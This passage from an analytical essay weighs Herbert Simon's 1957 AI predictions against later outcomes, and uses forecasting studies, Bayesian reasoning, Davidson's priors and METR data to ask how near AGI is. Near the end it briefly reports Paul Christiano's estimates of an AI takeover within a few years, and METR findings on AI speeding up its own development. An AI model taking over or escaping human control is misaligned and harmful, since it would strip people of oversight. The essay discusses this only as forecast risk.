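Shortening the psychology prediction can make it easier or harder to fulfil. Conversable Economist ends it at "qualitative statements" and omits the requirement that they be about computer programs, so almost any verbal theory would count. This was presumably a slip, since the blog quotes the rest of the talk at length. Wikipedia's article leaves out the qualitative statements, so only theories that are programs would count. Simon made the same cut when he recalled the list in 1994, even though it made his own prediction harder to fulfil.

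*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* also lists two predictions from the same talk as failures on separate occasions. It credits the chess prediction to Simon in 1957 and the theorem prediction to Simon and Newell in 1958, and places two later forecasts, one by Simon and one by Minsky, between them. The page omits the talk's predictions about music and psychology.

The most serious change replaces the four predictions with a different one. *Biography · Herbert A. Simon*, an online history page, says that in 1957 Simon predicted machines capable of any human work within twenty years. He made that forecast in 1960. The wrong date makes the 1957 talk appear to predict something like AGI by 1977, but the talk's only claim of that kind had no deadline. The page also quotes Russell as calling *Principia Mathematica* "this dreary book", a phrase that is not in his reply to Simon.

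### The score in December 2026

The dates in the table are those of the outcomes already described. Both the strict and the lenient reading leave out the ten-year deadline here, to show how late each outcome was.

| Prediction | Strict reading | Years late | Lenient reading | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | not met: no computer has held the title | – | May 1997, Deep Blue | 29½ |
| Theorem | 24 November 2026, the matrix exponent | 59 | October 1996, EQP | 29 |
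| Music | not met: critics in general have not accepted it | – | 1990s, Cope's albums | about 30 |
| Psychology | not met: most theories are not programs or statements about them | – | late 1970s, for memory, attention and problem solving | about 10 |

None of these dates falls before November 1967, so a reader who treats the deadline as part of the forecast, as Keenable does, counts no successes, while one who ignores it can count from one to four. Acquisition Talk counted one in 2019, the chess match, and did not mention EQP. Simon himself counted three successes, all on time, and conceded only the chess prediction.

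On a strict reading, only one of the four predictions has come true, the one about a theorem, and it did not come true until November 2026. Even that one may not count for someone who thinks a machine must choose its own question to "discover" a theorem.

Simon chose the ten-year deadline himself, so it is fair to judge him as a forecaster by how many of his predictions had come true by then. The only serious argument for counting one as correct concerns psychology, where the last clause of his prediction was loose enough to cover much of what psychologists were writing by 1967. The later dates are relevant to a different question, whether computers could do these things at all.

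*Dinner with Simon* says the prediction came true "three decades late", referring only to the chess. The figure also fits the theorem and music predictions, but only on the lenient reading, which accepts a theorem of doubtful importance and a few favourable reviews. It is far too long for the psychology prediction and matches nothing in the strict column. Writers who say the prediction "took 40 years" also mean the chess match, but they count from the talk instead of the deadline.

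### Why people remember the chess

The chess prediction was settled by a public match with a clear winner. Kasparov resigned the last game on 11 May 1997, and the next day Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, wrote in the New York Times that the machine had "unseated humanity". According to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), the result "made front pages everywhere". The laboratory issued a press release about EQP's proof, but the program had no human opponent to defeat. No single event settled the other two predictions, which depended on critics and psychologists.

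But the chess prediction was already the best known before Deep Blue won. The New York Times mentioned only that prediction in 1996, and Dreyfus gave it far more space than the theorem prediction in 1965 and 1972. One reason is that the early researchers had treated chess as much more than a game. In their 1983 book, which Muehlhauser quotes, Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled a belief that anyone who understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". So missing the date could look like a failure of the whole field. The 2026 history blog post *Deep Blue vs Kasparov 1997* calls it AI's "most visible failure".

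Computers' later success at chess did not count as much in AI's favour as their earlier failure had counted against it. Hofstadter told the New York Times in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised that it didn't. Dreyfus similarly changed his position. In 1972 he wrote that the best chess program had stopped improving, which was just what one would expect "given the limitations of digital computers". But on television in 1997 he said that chess was cut off from the rest of human life, and that "everybody knew that eventually computers would win".

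## Is the delay evidence against AGI arriving soon?

People who bring up the 1957 predictions today are usually arguing about AGI. Some conclude that it is not near, some that it is impossible, and some that the people who predict it or warn about it deserve little attention.

The delay is not evidence that AGI is impossible. Computers eventually beat the world chess champion and proved important theorems, so Simon was wrong about the dates. If anything, these successes count against people such as Dreyfus, who thought digital computers could not get far with such problems. The case might support the other two conclusions, but only if today's AGI forecasters reason much as Simon did.

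### The argument that experts are repeating the mistake

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the delay is evidence against AGI arriving soon. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a cycle of AI "springs" and "winters". A few impressive results lead researchers to predict rapid progress, and governments and companies fund the work. Then progress stalls and the funding disappears. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, during a winter, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

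Besides Simon, she cites Claude Shannon and Elon Musk. Shannon, who was cautious by the standards of the time, said in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In 2019, Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within about a year.

Mitchell blames four mistakes for this overconfidence. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Another is to assume that what people find hard is also hard for machines. Walking down a crowded pavement is easier for people than playing chess, but it turned out to be much harder for computers.

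Researchers also mislead themselves with the names they give parts of their programs. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he should be showing, and suggested calling it "G0034" instead. The last mistake Mitchell describes is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain, when human thought may depend on having a body and emotions.

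This fits the 1957 talk rather well, since Simon extrapolated from small successes and used "think", "learn" and "create" to describe programs that each did one small thing. If experts have made this mistake for more than sixty years because of how people think about intelligence, today's experts are probably making it too.

Some of Mitchell's evidence is weaker now, however. In 2021 she listed "conversational companions" among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, but ChatGPT appeared the following year. She also quoted Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. His prediction looks much more plausible now, although whether he was right depends on the definition of human level.

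The first-step objection was also more convincing when every program did only one thing, such as proving theorems (the Logic Theorist) or playing checkers (Samuel's program). A single language model can now hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems, so an improvement in such a model is better evidence about general ability than Deep Blue's victory was. Mitchell's argument about bodies is harder to dismiss, but it applies more to robots than to intellectual work.

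### What studies of past forecasts found

Several researchers have tried to study a proper sample of predictions instead of relying on famous examples. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, usually the date the forecaster gave or the middle of a range.

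They expected experts to be bad at forecasting AGI. People become good at judging when they make similar judgements often and soon learn whether they were right. A chess player gets feedback within hours, but someone who forecasts AGI may wait decades.

The data seemed to support this. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39 per cent). Fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They rejected the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save themselves from death, because only 12 of 55 had chosen a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

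Both main conclusions have since been questioned. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet when comparing experts with non-experts. The column they used apparently recorded how someone justified a forecast, not whether that person was an expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake.

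Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. The share who put AI between 10 and 25 years away was 54 per cent among people working specifically on AGI, 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else. The groups were small, but their forecasts appear to differ. The AGI researchers may have been more optimistic because of what they knew, or because optimists were more likely to choose that work.

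AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler problem with the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2010, about two-thirds of the failed forecasts are ten-year ones and hardly any are thirty-year ones, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. Failed forecasts will therefore have shorter timelines than the rest. If the two groups have similar timelines, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then later forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones. Lists of failed AI predictions have the same bias, because a forecast for 2100 can't have failed yet.

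AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, with 65 forecasts. This version leaves out duplicates, surveys and other unsuitable entries, and adds some missing forecasts. The forecasts from before and after 2000 were about equally optimistic. But in all six from before 1980, the predicted wait for AI was shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. The pioneers who published forecasts were therefore probably more optimistic than later forecasters.

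Simon and Newell's predictions were not typical of their time. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The largest group therefore expected AGI after 2022, and so far they have not been wrong. Respondents to later surveys also tended to give dates about a decade further off than similar people did in public statements. The field's famous quotations make it seem more confident than it was.

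Muehlhauser is also cautious because about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts came from early AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He adds that the searchers found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Experts published hardly any dates for about two decades, so it is wrong to say that they have always promised AGI in twenty years.

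This also weakens the evidence from Mitchell's cycle of optimism and disappointment. Muehlhauser thinks the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Those hopes failed, but few of the people who held them were forecasting AGI.

The studies do show that published dates for AGI deserve little trust on their own. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) similarly concluded from case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that forecasters should allow for more uncertainty. But allowing for more uncertainty means widening the range of dates in both directions, so forecasters should take early dates more seriously as well as late ones.

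### How much one failed forecast should count

Bayes's rule gives a way to work out how far a single failure should change someone's mind. Write the chance that AGI is near as odds, and multiply by how much likelier the evidence is if AGI is near than if it is far off:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if near) / P(evidence if far)

Let "near" mean within ten years, and suppose someone thought this had a 25 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, before hearing about Simon. The evidence is that a forecast of a chess champion by 1967 failed. If AGI is still far off in 2026, that forecast was very likely to fail, say 95 per cent. But if AGI is near, it was also very likely to fail, because the computers of 1967 were probably too slow. Say 90 per cent, to allow for the possibility that AI was always a little easier than people think. Then

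1/3 × 0.90/0.95 = 0.316

which is a chance of 24 per cent. The failure has lowered the estimate by one percentage point.

The exact figures are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that change the chance much. To halve it to 12.5 per cent, the forecast's failure would have to be more than twice as likely if AGI is far off as if it arrives by 2036. That would mean believing that, if AGI is coming by 2036, a computer would more likely than not have been chess champion by 1967.

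Simon's failure could matter more as evidence of how much to trust experts. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that AGI is near, and that experts would announce it 90 per cent of the time when it is near and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. Their announcement then triples the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, raising the chance to 50 per cent. But if history shows that they would announce it 90 per cent of the time either way, the announcement provides no evidence and the chance returns to 25 per cent.

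It does not go below 25 per cent, though. If experts are always optimistic, their optimism is not evidence about when AGI will arrive. It would be evidence that AGI is far off only if experts were more optimistic when AGI is far off than when it is near. Mitchell's cycle comes closest to explaining why they might be, since on her account optimism runs high just before progress stalls. But the cycle is based on two AI winters, and the next had not arrived five years after she wrote that the cycle was likely to continue.

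One talk is also a poor reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The four predictions came from the same two men and the same reasoning, so they do not count as four independent failures. The base rate also depends on which class is chosen. AI pioneers who guessed dates in the 1960s mostly failed, but Berliner's team, who extended a measured trend in chess ratings, forecast a computer champion by 1998 and were right to within a year about when a computer would be strong enough. Someone who expects AGI soon will want to class that forecast with Berliner's, while a sceptic will class it with Simon's. Choosing between the two requires examining the evidence behind the forecast, and after that the base rate adds little.

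### Seventy years without AGI

A better argument from history uses the whole delay and not just Simon's part of it. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since about 1956, when the Dartmouth meeting took place, and after 70 years they have not done it. (Anyone who thinks that the best systems of 2026 already qualify will reject this premise.)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Treat each year as a trial. After 70 failures the chance of AGI next year is 1/72, so the chance of another failure is 71/72. If that year fails too, the chance of a further failure is 72/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures is

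71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because everything else cancels. That leaves 10/81, or about 12 per cent, for AGI within ten years. So even a rule that looks at nothing except the record of failure does not make AGI soon a negligible possibility.

However, in 1956, with no failures yet, the rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, a bolder forecast than any Simon made in 1957. Davidson (2021) objected in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, and that anyone who starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure.

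The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial. With months instead of years, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 per cent. (By now the choice hardly matters. Monthly trials give 12.5 per cent for the next ten years.)

Davidson kept the basic method but let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the following year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

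To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. One consisted of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Another was the rare technology that transforms work and society. He settled on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and called all of the arguments for these numbers fairly weak. Putting them into his formula gives:

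| Chance in the first year | AGI within ten years, as of 1956 | AGI within ten years, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The delay makes a large difference only to someone who began with a very optimistic estimate, such as the one Laplace's rule gives. If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance to 1/370, a fall of less than a fifth, so a forecaster who already thought AGI might well take centuries learns little from the delay. Davidson therefore concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by then much below 5 per cent must have some other reason, such as a belief that the problem was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

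Counting years also gives 1957, when a handful of people had a few slow computers, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore also defined trials by growth in total research effort and in the computing power that developers put into their largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so the near future would add many trials compared with the number so far. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted research effort and 15 per cent when he counted computing power. His combined estimate was about 8 per cent, and he thought anything from 1 to 18 per cent was plausible.

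Davidson asked what someone would think if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He deliberately left out how close the field was getting, so his figures are not an estimate of what anyone should believe in December 2026. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It could now make them too low.

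One reader raised a more fundamental objection in a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model. He thought it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" for AGI or to give it a probability, and he called the framework useless. Research is not a series of separate chances at success, but Davidson also tested some models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances in those models were within a factor of two of his own. His choice of N affects the results far more than treating research as a series of trials does.

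### Faster computers

Computing power is also the most obvious difference between Simon's time and now. Mitchell quotes an estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match the human brain, given the right software. The fastest computer of 1967 ran about three million instructions a second, roughly 300 million times fewer. AI companies now buy chips by the hundred thousand, and each chip can do about 10^15 simple operations a second.

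If the estimate is roughly right, computers in 1967 were too slow for AGI, whatever Simon's generation had discovered, but hardware speed no longer rules it out. The failure to build AGI by then is therefore poor evidence about whether it will arrive soon.

Mitchell criticises the estimate because she doubts that matching the brain's speed would be enough. Armstrong and Sotala made a similar point about forecasts that AGI will arrive once computers reach some level. Such forecasts work only if all that is missing is effort and money, and most forecasters never show that no new ideas are needed. This is a good objection to predicting AGI from hardware alone, but it has lost some force since 2012, because much of the progress in language models has come from training similar networks on more data with more computing power.

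### Forecasts that were too slow

Lists of failed AI predictions rarely include the pessimistic ones. McDermott, the source of Mitchell's complaint about names, also led the 1984 panel at which AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter". He was about as unlikely to be misled by hype as anyone in the field, yet in 1996 he still thought that computers were many years from challenging the best chess players.

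In the article in which he admitted that mistake, McDermott also wrote that there were "no big breakthroughs on the horizon". He thought neural networks, which the press had hailed as a revolution, had become one more technique that seemed to work some of the time. That judgement looks worse today, because nearly all of the major advances in AI since about 2010 have come from neural networks.

AI has repeatedly done better at mathematics than forecasters expected. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition problems. They expected a score of about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but AI scored 50 per cent. Early in 2022 Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making AI systems safe, gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad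 by 2025. Models from two companies reached that standard in 2025.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem when nobody can predict the date of its solution. They added, reasonably, that its age suggested it was not about to be solved. Alpöge and Claude solved it 14 years later.

In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon wrote in 1963 that prophecies are more often than not "far too conservative", because people extend the past into the future along a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. In his own field, the claim that forecasts are usually too conservative was wrong for decades before it became right.

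Most of these cases concern particular tasks, as Simon's did, and AI can succeed at a task early while AGI stays far away, so they do not cancel out his. But they do show that experts, including sceptics, have not consistently been too optimistic. Someone who moves every AGI forecast later because of Simon's 1957 predictions should explain why the errors since 2021 don't justify moving it earlier.

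### What forecasters have to go on in 2026

Simon had very little evidence for judging the speed of progress, and forecasters now have much more. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the programming jobs that take skilled people an hour, its time horizon is one hour.

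*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original work, gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and nearly two hours for o3, released in 2025. That is an increase of about 3,600 times, or just under 12 doublings in six years. METR's own estimate was one doubling every seven months. Growth then sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts it at about ten times a year, or one doubling about every three and a half months, and says this suggests a median of three years to AGI.

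A small change in the rate makes a large difference to the timeline. Going from two hours to a working month of about 167 hours requires between six and seven doublings, which would take nearly four years at seven months each and less than two years at the faster rate. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Simon also assumed, without saying so, that difficulty rises evenly with skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a similar assumption in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the scale was close to even, so his correction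 changes the history of the trend more than it undermines the trend. Simon's forecast could not have been corrected in this way because he had no scale for difficulty.

The larger doubt is whether success at software tasks leads to AGI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest results, which cover longer and more open-ended tasks. Performance kept improving exponentially where a computer could check the answer, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

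The models' weakness on open-ended tasks is the best current evidence for Mitchell's side. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard in tasks like choosing a research direction. The proofs of 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to AI's ability at other intellectual work, as the Logic Theorist's were. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weakness didn't surprise him and that much more work was needed to understand it. He didn't say it would last, and one set of results can't show whether it will.

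METR has also looked at whether AI is speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) summarises METR's finding that benchmark scores at Anthropic were improving almost twice as fast as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the removed material was, according to the assessment, open to several interpretations.

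The forecasts of Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, go further than these measurements. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). The same month, he told Dwarkesh Patel there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

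| | Simon and Newell, 1957 | *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Christiano, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | four achievements within ten years | AGI, with a median of three years | superintelligence within a year, about one chance in three |
| Evidence | a few programs and the pace of research | a measured trend over several years | recent progress, and AI speeding up AI research |
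| Weakest point | no measure of the distance left | software tasks may not represent all work | relies heavily on his own judgement |

Of the two 2026 forecasts, Christiano's is more like Simon's, because much of it rests on an expert's sense of where the field is going. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his remark that the past few months had brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before "something really bad would happen". Nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive, so he cannot have learned the signs from experience. Another reason for doubt, which Patel raised, is that AI companies' revenue growth has slowed even while measured progress has doubled in speed.

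But Christiano avoided two of Simon's mistakes. First, he gave probabilities, whereas Simon said flatly that his predictions would come true. Christiano thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would not arrive by November 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, Bayes's rule says the odds on his view should fall by about a third (0.67/0.98 = 0.68) relative to the view of a sceptic who gave superintelligence a 2 per cent chance. Second, Christiano stated his main condition, that developers do not slow down, when he made the forecast, whereas Simon mentioned his condition about effort on chess only after his forecast had failed. Christiano's condition will make his forecast harder to score if governments intervene.

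Christiano's motives also differ from Simon's, at least on the surface. Bellman joked that hopeful forecasts bring honour to the people who make them. Christiano is forecasting a disaster, and he has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A sceptic can answer that warnings also attract attention and make the companies' products sound powerful. Either way, his motives are a reason to check his evidence rather than to judge the forecast without checking it.

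The chess prediction took four times as long as Simon said, and the theorem prediction, read strictly, took about seven times as long. Multiplying the forum post's three years by those factors gives AGI in about 2038 or 2047. There is no good reason to think the same factors apply, but even if they did, many people now working on AI would still be working when it arrived. A warning can also deserve attention without being probable. A government that prepares for catastrophes with a one-in-ten chance of happening should expect nine in ten of them not to happen.
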